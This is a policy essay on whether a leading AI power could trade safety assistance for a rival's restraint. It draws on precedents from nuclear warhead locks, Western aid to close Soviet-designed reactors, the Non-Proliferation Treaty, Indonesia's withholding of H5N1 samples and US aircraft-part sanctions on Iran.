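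They think the United States would struggle to make a credible promise if it were certain to gain overwhelming power alone. A credible promise would be easier if adversaries doubted that AI could provide such power, that the United States would get it first, or that the United States would use it against them. Adversaries who expected to catch up would also need reassurance only for a while. But a rival that had agreed to cap its computing power would have less reason to expect to catch up, so a one-sided cap would make American reassurance both more necessary and harder to provide.

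A rival can check a limit on the leader's chips more easily than it can check the leader's intentions. The draft treaty applies the same training limits to the United States and China and sends inspectors from each to the other's sites. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger guarantees that they left out of the main text. Each country could install switches on its own chip clusters that let the other country shut them down permanently, or new chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working.

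Hardware like this would make restraint harder to reverse, since a country that dropped its cap could lose the chips it needed to benefit from doing so. It would reduce the imbalance between knowledge, which the leader can't take back, and restraint, which the rival can end. But either government could use the switches to attack the other's economy in an unrelated crisis, so both would have good reason to refuse them.

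Limits on the leader may matter more for safety than limits on the rival. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when both countries race, and the leader's AI accounts for 67 percentage points of that. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, the chance falls to 29%, compared with 27% if both pause for 12 months. The rival's cooperation becomes important for longer pauses, because a leader that paused alone for more than a year would lose its lead. A joint two-year pause lowers the chance to 7%.

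These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to develop AI better than top human experts can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 94% after the leader's one-year pause and 79% after a joint two-year pause. With or without it, a deal that limits only the rival leaves the leader free to cause the catastrophe. A leader that wants to lower the total risk, and not only to stay ahead, therefore has reason to accept a limit of its own, even if the rival would agree to a deal that required less of the leader.

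## Nuclear safety help: given, refused and made conditional

Since the early 1960s, governments have been deciding whether to make a rival's nuclear technology safer and what to ask for in return. Their experience is relevant to AI because a nuclear accident can also harm the country that withheld its help. Overall, safety help alone led to little restraint. Several countries closed dangerous reactors, but mainly to get something else, such as European Union membership.

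### Locks for nuclear warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. A thief or disobedient officer who has the weapon can't arm it without the code. The first American versions were little more than combination locks. Engineers later built the locks into the warheads, which made them harder to bypass. A government can describe the basic idea without revealing anything about its bombs, but it can hardly help a rival install an advanced lock without discussing how warheads work.

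The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four American decisions about this kind of technology in his 2024 study *Keep Your Enemies Safer*. In the first, between 1961 and 1963, the United States disclosed the concept of the lock to the Soviet Union. American officials hoped the Soviets would share safety ideas in return but did not make this a condition.

The United States had good reason not to bargain. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, and sharing the idea of a lock would not have made Soviet bombs more powerful. A threat to withhold the idea would therefore have been hard to believe. Soviet engineers could also design their own locks once they knew the concept. It is less clear how much the disclosure changed, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control of their weapons.

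The United States went much further with Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. From 1994 to 2005, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on warhead safety and security. They agreed in advance on what they could discuss, and shared procedures and general techniques instead of weapon designs. Each side learnt from the other, and neither had to limit its arsenal to take part.

A larger American programme, Cooperative Threat Reduction, paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan* (2005) points out that Russia had already agreed to cut its long-range nuclear forces under the START I treaty. The remaining questions were how fast to make the cuts and who would pay for them. The programme looks more like a trade of help for restraint, but the money helped Russia carry out a promise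 it had made for other reasons. American officials also gave blankets to guards at one facility after finding that they were leaving their posts to collect firewood.

The programme helped Russia guard and store weapons that it was taking out of service, so the United States did not have to improve the active Russian arsenal. Critics still argued that the help freed Russian money for other military spending. An AI leader that paid for a rival's safety work would face the same objection, because the rival could move its own safety researchers and computing power to work on making its models more capable.

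### Why China and Pakistan did not get the locks

Chinese scientists asked for help with warhead locks in the 1990s, but the United States did not provide it, even though the two countries' weapons scientists knew each other. Siegfried Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that a Chinese delegation visited the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1978 to discuss basic physics. Harold Agnew, who ran the laboratory at the time, later became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site, where he walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples for his former colleagues to analyse.

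Formal exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories began only in 1994 and ended in 1999, amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen American weapon secrets. The scientists had about five years to build the trust that a request for advanced locks required. The American exchange with Russia lasted eleven years.

American officials had a legal problem with helping Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states and forbids them to help any other country acquire nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty and aren't among the five. A lock built into a nuclear weapon is part of the weapon, so supplying one to Pakistan could count as forbidden help.

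Officials also worried that the locks would make the weapons easier to deploy. The Congressional Research Service explains that Pakistan had strong incentives to move nuclear weapons towards the front, because its conventional forces were weaker than India's and its doctrine allowed it to use them first. A commander who trusted the locks might be more willing to send out weapons that would otherwise have stayed in storage. This is an example of risk compensation, and it complicates the choice that Feaver and Niou modelled.

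The United States could have offered the locks on condition that Pakistan stored its warheads separately from its missiles. That would have limited the danger that the locks created. But Pakistan was so secretive about its weapons that American officials would have struggled to check whether it was keeping its promise, and the treaty problem would have remained.

A law for the 2003 fiscal year made it American policy to encourage India and Pakistan to stop nuclear tests, leave their nuclear weapons undeployed and tighten export controls by September 2003. A separate clause called for better protection of nuclear weapons and material against theft and unauthorised use. As the Congressional Research Service describes the law, Congress set these as goals and did not offer locks in exchange for them.

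Pakistan also had reason to be wary of safety help. The easiest way to protect weapons from thieves is to keep them in a few well-guarded places, but that makes them easier for an enemy to destroy in a surprise attack. Russia could largely ignore this risk when it consolidated its stores, but Pakistan feared an Indian strike. A Chinese AI laboratory might have a similar worry about an American security measure that required it to keep all its model weights in one place.

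### Ding's explanation and its limits

Ding's explanation combines how complex the technology is with how much contact the two sides' technical experts have. A country can share a simple safety idea with almost anyone. A complex technique depends on know-how that people can pass on only by working together, and working more closely raises the risk that they will reveal something sensitive. So a government is likely to share a complex technique only if its experts already know and trust their counterparts.

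This fits all four cases. The Soviet Union needed only the concept. By the 1990s, the technology was more complex. The United States shared it with Russia, where contact between laboratories was extensive, but not with China or Pakistan, where contact was much more limited.

But four cases are too few to separate the effect of contact between scientists from the effect of politics. American and Russian scientists worked together for so long partly because their governments wanted them to, and the exchanges with China ended because of a political scandal. With Pakistan, treaty law might have been enough to prevent a transfer even if the scientists had known each other for years. The United States was the country deciding whether to help in every case, and another country might decide differently.

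The theory is also of little help in judging whether conditions work. It explains when a country shares safety technology, but the United States did not demand a limit on weapons in exchange for the locks in any of the four cases. The cases therefore can't show whether China would have accepted such a limit.

Ding's explanation suggests that a leader in AI can easily pass on the idea behind a test for deception, but will need much closer contact with its rival to transfer a full training process. The comparison with nuclear safety may be weaker for software, because working code contains many details that an engineer would otherwise have to explain. If close contact were still needed, the leader's researchers would have to build a relationship with the rival's researchers before there was a deal, and might give away part of what the leader hoped to trade.

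RAND accepts that experts need a record of working together before a crisis makes cooperation urgent. But it suggests that talks with China should perhaps cover risk-management procedures or incident reporting rather than technical matters, since technical help might also advance Chinese capabilities. This would protect American secrets, but it might not create the kind of contact that Ding thinks a complex transfer requires, because the people who write reporting rules often don't train models.

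### Paying to make Soviet reactors safer

The closest precedent for exchanging safety help for restraint involved nuclear power stations. The 1986 explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material over eastern Europe and Scandinavia. By 1994, 58 Soviet-designed reactors were operating in the former Soviet Union and in central and eastern Europe. Western experts thought that 25 of them fell well below international standards and that no affordable upgrade could fix them. Fifteen were RBMKs, the Chernobyl type, and ten were an early version of the VVER 440 design. They had weak emergency cooling and fire protection, and no containment structure to hold in radioactive material after an accident.

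The G7 group of rich democracies agreed on an emergency safety plan in July 1992. The following year it set up the Nuclear Safety Account, a fund managed by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD). According to the EBRD's *Nuclear Safety Account*, the fund paid for urgent improvements in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Russia, and later in Ukraine. Donors made its grants for the most dangerous plants conditional on commitments to close them.

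The wider G7 plan tried to avoid prolonging these plants' lives. Donors would pay for quick improvements at the oldest reactors, which they hoped would soon shut. Only newer reactors would get upgrades meant to keep them running. But better fire protection and better-trained staff make it easier to justify keeping any reactor open. The US General Accounting Office, which audits programmes for Congress, warned in *Nuclear Safety* (1994) that without a commitment to close the reactors, the assistance might encourage their continued operation.

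The grants were also small compared with what closure would cost. Donors had pledged about $157 million to the account by June 1994. The head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that replacing the least safe plants would take eight to ten years and cost about $20 billion. If he meant the 25 worst reactors, that comes to $800 million each, compared with about $6 million each in pledges. A government that closed a reactor in return for a grant would lose far more than it gained, unless it was very afraid of an accident.

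Donors were slow to deliver as well. By May 1994, they had planned or started projects worth about $785 million across the whole G7 effort, but had completed only 7% by value. Some contractors refused to begin without protection from being sued after an accident. An AI company might demand the same protection before letting a foreign rival rely on its safety technique.

The results were poor for the rest of the decade. The General Accounting Office found in 1996 that none of the highest-risk reactors had closed and that one in Armenia had restarted. Ukraine then closed one of the two reactors still running at Chernobyl. By April 2000, donors had contributed about $1.9 billion to make Soviet-designed reactors safer, but the number of highest-risk reactors was still 25 because the Armenian restart had offset the Ukrainian closure.

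The General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Safety* (2000) reports that experts from 32 countries and international organisations thought the assistance had made the reactors safer, though nobody could measure by how much. Several experts also said it had encouraged countries to keep their reactors open. Russia's economy minister said in May 1999 that foreign assistance was helping his country modernise its reactors, including those that donors wanted shut. Running a safer reactor for longer could cancel out the safety gain, just as deploying more AI systems could cancel out the gain from better alignment.

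### How Bulgaria came to close Kozloduy

The limits of the grants are clearest in Bulgaria, which had four of the early VVER 440s at Kozloduy, on the Danube. *The Kozloduy NPP*, a history of the plant, dates Bulgaria's grant agreement with the Nuclear Safety Account to 16 June 1993 and describes a conflict with Western governments that continued for years afterwards. Bulgaria had committed to closing reactors, but in 1998 it adopted an energy programme under which all four would run for the rest of their working lives, according to the Bulgarian nuclear regulator's official report, *Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

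The General Accounting Office attributed Bulgaria's broken promise to a shortage of replacement energy. Kozloduy produced about 40% of the country's electricity, most of it cheaply. Donors had few good ways to punish Bulgaria, because they could not take back the training they had given, and cutting off further safety work would have made an accident more likely.

In November 1999, Bulgaria agreed to close its four older reactors in return for talks on joining the EU, according to BBC News' *Bulgaria agrees nuclear shut-down* (1999). Units 1 and 2 would close by 2003, and the two sides would settle the dates for units 3 and 4 later. The European Commission also lent €212.5 million to modernise the plant's newer reactors, units 5 and 6. CORDIS's *Bulgarian nuclear plants to modernise with community funds* describes the loan as part of the agreement to close the older ones.

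Bulgaria shut units 1 and 2 on 31 December 2002. It fought harder to keep units 3 and 4, which had an improved design. In the energy policy negotiations, the government asked for an expert review of their safety and wanted the EU to reconsider the closure dates based on the results. The energy minister, Milko Kovachev, said he would accept any date if the EU guaranteed this, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4*.

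The EU agreed to the review but not to the guarantee. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported that the EU would insist on closure whatever the reviewers found. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Bulgaria* reports that 75% of Bulgarians in a 2005 poll wanted to keep the two reactors running. The government shut them anyway at the end of December 2006, and Bulgaria joined the EU the next day.

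A fixed rule was easier to enforce than one that depended on a technical judgement, because Bulgaria could not delay closure by disputing the findings. But Bulgaria also gained nothing in the negotiations from any work that had made units 3 and 4 safer. An AI agreement could have the same fault if it held a rival to a compute cap regardless of how well its models did in safety tests, because the cap would give the rival no reason to make its models safer.

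### What secured closure elsewhere

Bulgaria was not the only country that closed reactors after somebody offered more than safety improvements.

| Reactor | Main incentive to close it | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1 and 2, Bulgaria | Talks on EU membership | December 2002 |
| Kozloduy 3 and 4, Bulgaria | EU membership | December 2006 |
| Ignalina 1, Lithuania | EU membership | 2004 |
| Ignalina 2, Lithuania | EU membership | 2009 |
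| Chernobyl 3, Ukraine | Help with replacement power | December 2000 |

Lithuania had two large RBMK reactors at Ignalina. The Nuclear Safety Account paid for a safety assessment of the plant, and the EBRD's *Ignalina photo gallery* says European regulators thought improvements could not fully remove the main dangers. As part of joining the EU, Lithuania agreed to close both reactors early. It joined in 2004 and shut the second reactor five years later, keeping its promise after it had received the main reward, membership. By then it was bound by EU law and was receiving European money to dismantle the plant.

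Ukraine was not about to join the EU, so donors offered help replacing Chernobyl's electricity. The EBRD planned to lend $215 million towards a $1.48 billion project to complete two newer reactors. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the loan required confirmation that Chernobyl had closed permanently and assurances about the independence of Ukraine's nuclear regulator. Requiring closure before payment protected the bank from a broken promise, but Ukraine had to give up a working reactor and trust that the money would follow.

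Russia had 15 of the 25 worst reactors in 1994, and all the highest-risk ones there were still running in April 2000. The donors could not offer Russia a reward comparable to EU membership. Experts told the General Accounting Office that countries would run these reactors for as long as it suited them economically, and the contrast with Bulgaria and Lithuania fits that view. But Russia was also much larger and harder to pressure, so the contrast can't show how much the missing reward mattered.

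EU membership worked better as an incentive than safety help, partly because of its value and partly because the threat to withhold it was more credible. Withholding safety help made an accident more likely, so a donor's threat to do so was hard to believe. Admitting Bulgaria to the EU would not have made Kozloduy safer, so fear of an accident gave European governments no reason to admit the country before it closed the reactors. The EU could also easily see whether Bulgaria had complied, since a power station can't secretly supply a large part of a country's electricity.

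Money still mattered, because it dealt with the problem that had led Bulgaria to break its earlier promise. An international fund set up by the EBRD in June 2001 helps dismantle the closed units and reduce the effect on Bulgaria's energy supply. It had received more than €1.2 billion by the end of 2023. The EU separately agreed to provide €210 million for 2007 to 2009, according to Oireachtas (2010), a reply in the Irish parliament, and in 2005 Bulgaria had asked for another €300 million. Closing four reactors cost donors several times what they had pledged to the whole Nuclear Safety Account by 1994.

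The United States could offer China chips or lower tariffs. Like EU membership, these can be withheld without making the other side's technology more dangerous, but they are worth much less to China than membership was to Bulgaria. The loan for Kozloduy's newer reactors is a more useful model. The EU helped Bulgaria improve the reactors it would keep and required it to close those that Western experts considered impossible to make safe. Similarly, a leader in AI could share alignment techniques for the systems a rival already runs if the rival agreed not to build systems that no known technique could control. That promise would be harder to check than the closure of a reactor, because a developer can train a model in secret and copy it.

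### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

The much larger Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, combines access to technology with restraint and inspection. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. Under Article III, they let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that they are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Many people read this as a trade of civilian technology for restraint, which is why Stafford and Trager saw it as a precedent for their AI deal.

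Dane Swango, who has studied the American role in designing the treaty, denies that it was such a bargain. The text partly supports this view. Article IV sets no amount or schedule for assistance, so a country that receives very little can't easily show that anybody has broken a promise. Article III also lets members supply civilian technology to countries outside the treaty, as long as inspectors monitor what they supply.

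Countries were also sharing nuclear technology long before the treaty. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed spreading its peaceful uses under international control, and thousands of scientists exchanged research at conferences in Geneva in 1955 and 1958. Hecker explains that Eisenhower thought sharing under strict regulation was safer than letting nuclear power spread without it. If countries could already get the technology, it seems unlikely that they gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for it. Many may have given them up because they did not want them, or because they wanted their neighbours to do the same.

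But the treaty's right to peaceful nuclear energy, in Article IV, applies only to countries that keep their promises not to seek weapons, and suppliers may not export nuclear material without inspections. This arrangement is more like a licence than a sale, because a country risks losing access if it cheats but doesn't earn a set amount of technology by showing restraint.

Canada's reactor deal with India shows why inspections matter. In the 1950s, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor after India promised to use it peacefully, but the deal did not include the inspections that the Non-Proliferation Treaty later required. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but it could not take back the plutonium or what Indian engineers had learnt.

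Even inspected assistance can undermine the restraint it is meant to reward. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries which received technical aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle through the International Atomic Energy Agency were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle includes making reactor fuel and handling it after use, and some of the same skills help a country produce material for a bomb.

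Part of this link could run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has reason to ask for fuel-cycle aid. Researchers can try to control for such motives statistically but can't observe them directly. The finding is still a reason to worry about capability spillover. If a rival accepts a compute cap in return for a training method, it may learn enough from the method to need less computing power, and the cap would then restrain it less than the leader planned.

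### Help without a price, and help withdrawn

China's nuclear programme provides some evidence about both unconditional cooperation and refusal. The Soviet Union had promised to help China build a bomb, but it ended its assistance in the late 1950s as relations broke down. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Hecker believes the break helped the programme succeed by forcing China to rely on its own scientists. But China had already received Soviet training and equipment, so its success doesn't show that a country can easily do without help from the start. The break also concerned weapons technology, which China wanted very badly, and a rival denied an alignment technique might not work as hard to develop its own.

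American cooperation with China on civilian nuclear safety came later and had a different result. Hecker credits it with helping China build a modern regulatory system and guard its nuclear material better. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and now promotes international rules on nuclear security. Hecker took part in some of this history as a leading figure in the American weapons laboratories, so he may be inclined to view it favorably. China might also have adopted many of the same practices without American help.

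The cooperation did not limit China's arsenal. Hecker writes that China is moving towards being a near-peer of the United States and Russia in nuclear weapons. He rejects the common American belief that China advanced mainly by copying and stealing American secrets. If he is right, the United States got safer Chinese reactors and better-guarded nuclear material without contributing much to the build-up, but it also had no leverage to stop it.

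## Virus samples and aircraft parts: safety goods withheld as leverage

Some governments have openly withheld things that protect people to put pressure on others. From late 2006, Indonesia refused to send samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO) unless poorer countries got fairer access to vaccines. The United States has blocked the sale of aircraft parts to Iran for decades as part of much wider sanctions. Indonesia helped win new international rules, but it was also the country most exposed to the virus. The danger from Iran's ageing aircraft fell mainly on people in Iran, so the United States could keep up its pressure at little risk to itself.

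### Why Indonesia stopped sending samples

For about fifty years, countries had sent flu samples to laboratories in a WHO network without asking for anything in return. The laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing, and drug companies used the same samples to make vaccines. H5N1 made the tracking especially important. People rarely caught it, but most known cases were fatal, and scientists feared that it would mutate to spread easily between people. Hong's *Viral Sovereignty* (2018) reports 116 human cases in Indonesia between July 2005 and December 2007, the most in the world, with a fatality rate of 81%.

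In late 2006, Indonesian officials learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to the WHO. The WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without asking the countries that supplied the samples (Fidler, 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). Indonesia could end up unable to afford a vaccine made from the virus it had supplied.

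There was also far too little vaccine for everyone. *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2019* estimates that in 2006 the world's factories, most of them in rich countries, could make 1.5 billion doses of pandemic vaccine a year. Each person might need two doses against H5N1, in which case a year's output would have covered at most 750 million of the world's more than 6 billion people.

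Indonesia stopped sending samples that December. Its officials later explained why in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (Sedyaningsih et al., 2008). They argued that a country has sovereignty over biological material found on its territory, that the WHO's system should be transparent, and that rich and poor countries should benefit from it fairly. They also said that laboratories had repeatedly broken the UN's guidelines on sharing samples (Devex, 2008).

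Fidler finds the legal claim plausible, because no treaty in force at the time required Indonesia to share. New International Health Regulations took effect in June 2007, but they require countries to report "public health information" and don't make clear whether that includes samples. He is less persuaded by Indonesia's appeal to the principles of the Convention on Biological Diversity. Countries wrote that treaty partly to stop foreign companies from profiting from plants and other resources that local people had looked after, whereas Indonesians had not looked after H5N1 and their government wanted to eradicate it.

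### A refusal with gaps

Agreements to end the dispute kept failing. In February 2007, Indonesia and the WHO announced that sharing would resume and that countries in the region would meet to discuss access to vaccines. UN News' *Indonesia to resume supplying UN health agency with bird flu virus samples* quotes a WHO statement praising Indonesia's "leadership" in drawing attention to the needs of developing countries. After the meeting in March, David Heymann, a senior WHO official, said that they had "struck a balance" between sharing viruses and sharing the benefits, but Indonesia still held back its samples. The United States and Japan agreed to give $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccine, but that didn't end the dispute either.

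Indonesia sent three samples in May, shortly before the annual assembly of the WHO's member states. Heymann reported in August that the samples contained no viable virus, according to CIDRAP's *Indonesia*. At the assembly, last-minute negotiations produced a resolution that asked the WHO to create a vaccine stockpile and draft fairer terms for sharing viruses.

In September, Indonesia shared samples from two fatal cases in Bali, and it resumed deliveries in February 2008. Clinica's *Indonesia shares flu virus samples as crisis persists* cites a newspaper report that the president prompted the February delivery after his health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, accused the United States of misusing samples. These deliveries suggest that Indonesia struggled to sustain a complete refusal, perhaps because its leaders disagreed about it.

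Critics thought even a partial refusal put everyone in danger. Heymann said it was endangering global health, and *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* called it "distressing and potentially dangerous". The American delegation to the 2007 assembly said withholding flu viruses would violate the new health regulations. *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* says that some Western governments feared setting a precedent for "viral blackmail", and that Supari's campaign was partly meant to impress voters at home.

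Mike Leavitt, the US health secretary, summed up Supari's position as "share samples, get paid". He warned that if countries linked samples to payment in any form, there would be "no end to the demands". Supari's adviser Widjaja Lukito replied that Indonesia didn't want money for its samples. He suggested lower vaccine prices for poorer countries, bulk purchasing, or an international trust to pay for vaccines. Taipei Times (2008), which reported the exchange, found that many health experts thought Supari had a point about the old system but was making it harder to tell whether the virus was becoming more dangerous.

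Fidler describes a legal interpretation that would have partly met both demands. Countries would have to share samples for surveillance but could still negotiate over the vaccines that companies made from them. Indonesia later moved towards something similar. By October 2009, Sedyaningsih had become health minister, and her government wanted each sample sent abroad to be covered by a contract permitting diagnosis but not commercial use, according to Taipei Times (2009).

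### What the refusal won

In May 2011, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which links virus samples to vaccines through two standard contracts. As *Navigating the policy landscape* explains, one contract covers samples passed between laboratories in the WHO's network. The other is a legally binding agreement between the WHO and any outside body, such as a drug company, that receives samples from the network. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* says that vaccine makers are typically expected to give the WHO at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, or to reserve at least that much at an affordable price.

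Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026) report in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* that 17 manufacturers have signed agreements to supply the WHO. These companies would probably make about 87% of the world's pandemic flu vaccine, and their commitments amount to about 11% of world output. In the best case, the WHO would get 940 million doses in the first year, enough for 470 million people at two doses each. The WHO has also collected more than $350 million from manufacturers to help 86 countries prepare for a pandemic. Before the dispute, companies could use the network's virus samples without owing anything in return.

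Indonesia's refusal was not the only cause of these changes. The WHO had launched a plan in 2006 to expand vaccine production, and by 2016 the world could make an estimated 6.37 billion doses of pandemic vaccine a year. A WHO project that helped developing countries set up their own production accounted for 338 to 600 million doses of new capacity between 2007 and 2015, according to *Challenges and successes for the grantees and the Technical Advisory Group*. The 2009 swine flu pandemic also gave governments another reason to reach the final agreement. Indonesia's refusal probably contributed more to the contracts than to the new factories, because the contracts linked samples to vaccines, as Indonesia had demanded. Fidler concluded in 2008 that the dispute showed withholding samples could force the WHO and rich countries to deal with a problem they had neglected.

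No flu pandemic has tested the contracts yet. Rawlings and colleagues, who work for the WHO and so have reason to emphasise the framework's success, acknowledge that national export rules could override it. Rich vaccine-producing countries restricted exports during the COVID-19 pandemic. If they did so again, a manufacturer could owe vaccine to the WHO but be unable to ship it. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts that the WHO has had as much bargaining power with companies as negotiators expected.

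The WHO would divide the vaccine doses by risk and need, with priority for developing countries, particularly those where the disease is spreading. Indonesia has no special claim to the doses, so it took much of the risk of withholding virus samples for a gain it shares with many other countries.

### What it cost in surveillance

While the dispute continued, scientists knew less about how H5N1 was changing in Indonesia, the country with the most human deaths from the virus. *Improving global influenza surveillance* counted the published sequences of one important H5N1 gene and found gaps for Indonesia in 2008, 2010 and early 2011, even though people there were still catching the virus. Egypt, Vietnam and Cambodia had gaps too, so the dispute probably explains only part of the gaps in Indonesia.

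*Genetic characterization of H5N1 influenza viruses isolated from chickens in Indonesia* analyzed eight viruses isolated in 2010 and found that H5N1 was still evolving. It stated that "little is known" about the strains that had been circulating there in recent years.

H5N1 didn't cause a pandemic in this period, so the missing samples led to no known disaster. But nobody could have predicted that with certainty in 2007. If the virus had started to spread easily between people, laboratories might have noticed later without the samples, and vaccine makers might have begun with an outdated strain. People everywhere would have been in more danger, and people in Indonesia would probably have been among the first to fall ill.

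### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

Leavitt's fear that other countries would set conditions has partly come true. In 2016, Brazilian law made it hard for foreign researchers to get samples of the Zika virus. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* explains that negotiations over access became unnecessary when Zika reached Puerto Rico, where American government researchers could easily get samples. A leader in AI would similarly lose its leverage if a second laboratory published an equivalent technique.

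The WHO's members are negotiating terms for sharing many other dangerous pathogens. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO, but left the hardest part, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, for an annex. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that members extended the talks because they couldn't finish the annex in time for their May 2026 assembly, and that countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is ready.

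A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026, again without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators claimed significant progress and will meet again in January, February and March, aiming to finish before the assembly in May 2027. Even the annex's scope was unsettled in September. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that a note in the draft left open whether to exclude flu viruses.

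Much of the disagreement is about genetic sequences, which researchers can use instead of a physical sample for some work. The 2011 contracts cover samples but not sequence data. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Nobody would then know which companies had used developing countries' data, so those countries would have no guarantee of getting the vaccines and treatments made from it. An alignment technique poses the same problem, because once it has spread, its owner may not know who is using it.

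### Aircraft parts for Iran

In 2007 Iran submitted a paper, *The Safety Deficiencies Arising out of the United States Sanctions*, to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation. According to the paper, American sanctions stop US companies from selling aircraft, engines and spare parts to Iranian airlines, stop most foreign companies from reselling American-made equipment to them, and stop foreign workshops from servicing Iranian aircraft if the job involves fitting American parts.

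Iran and Cuba, which was also under an American embargo, had raised the issue at ICAO's assembly in 2004. They argued that the agency should treat it as a safety problem even though the embargoes had political origins. The commission that heard them called the matter "complex, delicate and sensitive", couldn't resolve it, and asked the president of ICAO's council to pursue it through his "good offices", meaning informal diplomacy.

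An ICAO team visited Iran in April 2005. By Iran's account, the team found that the sanctions had endangered flight safety, and ICAO recommended that the United States recommit to the Chicago Convention, the civil aviation treaty. An independent agency's finding is better evidence than Iran's own complaint, but Iran has an obvious interest in how people interpret it.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control can license exceptions to the US sanctions on Iran for flight safety. In principle, it can approve a part that would prevent a crash while still refusing to let Iran buy new airliners. But many parts that make an aircraft safer also keep it in service, so approving them reduces the economic pressure. Iran complained that ICAO's recommendations left safety to the "discretion and the whim" of that office.

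A missing licence can also affect people outside Iran. Iran's *Unilateral Decisions Effects on International Civil Aviation and Global Air Navigation Plan* says that the lack of a licence disrupted height monitoring of Iranian aircraft. This monitoring checks that aircraft fly at the altitude their instruments show, which matters when planes from several countries pass above and below each other.

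### Whether the sanctions caused crashes

Iran's *ICAO Paradigm Shift Towards Civil Aviation Embargoes* (2022) claims that many people have died in crashes of ageing aircraft as a "direct consequence" of the embargo, but it names no accident and offers no evidence.

A count of deaths on Iranian airliners can't show whether withholding aircraft parts made flying more dangerous, because some of those deaths had other causes. The deadliest loss came in 1988, when an American warship shot down an Iran Air jet and killed all 290 people on board. In 1993, a passenger jet collided with a military aircraft near Tehran. Several of the airliners that crashed were built in Russia and didn't depend on American parts the way a Boeing does, although sanctions may have pushed Iranian airlines towards buying Russian aircraft.

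To blame the sanctions for a particular crash, investigators would have to show that a part failed, that the airline couldn't replace it because of the sanctions, and that a new part would have prevented the crash. It would be easier to show that the sanctions made accidents more common. If they raised the accident rate by half (an invented figure), one accident in three would be due to them, even if nobody could say which ones. To estimate the real increase, researchers would need to compare Iran with a country that had similar aircraft, pilots, airports and regulators but no sanctions. Iran's 2007 and 2022 papers contain no such comparison. Older aircraft and scarce parts probably made flying in Iran more dangerous, but there is no good basis for estimating how many people died as a result.

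The safety argument has not persuaded other governments to end the restrictions. Iran told ICAO in *Protecting International Civil Aviation from the Effects of Unilateral Economic Sanctions* (2025) that the issue "remains unresolved" and asked countries to exempt civil aviation from sanctions. Russia made a similar appeal that year. Its airlines operate more than 700 jets, mostly Airbus and Boeing, and Western countries stopped supplying parts for them after the invasion of Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Russia asks UN aviation agency ICAO to ease sanctions over safety concerns* (2025). Russia did not win enough support at the ICAO assembly, ch-aviation reported, though many governments were probably judging the war as well as the safety argument.

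Access to aircraft had some value in bargaining with Iran. In the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief that included permission to buy passenger aircraft. Aircraft were a small part of a large package, so the deal doesn't show that withholding them alone would have won those limits.

### Which case an alignment advance resembles

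The most important difference between the two cases is who was in danger.

| | Virus samples | Aircraft parts | Alignment advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is most at risk without it | Indonesians, then people everywhere | Mainly passengers on Iranian aircraft | The rival's own users, or everyone if a failure spreads |
| Whether the recipient can copy it | Yes | Only with difficulty | Usually |
| Whether the recipient needs more later | Yes, because the virus changes | Yes, because parts wear out | Yes for tests that need updating, often not for a single method |

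An alignment advance that could prevent a catastrophe resembles a virus sample more than an aircraft part, because withholding it also endangers the country that has it. By contrast, a worn-out engine on a domestic flight in Iran poses almost no danger to people in the United States.

Some alignment advances are more like aircraft parts. A method that stops Chinese medical chatbots from giving bad advice would mostly protect Chinese patients. The United States could withhold it for years at little risk to itself, which makes the threat easier to believe. But withholding it would endanger patients, who have no say over how much computing power Chinese laboratories use, and this raises the moral objection to harming bystanders.

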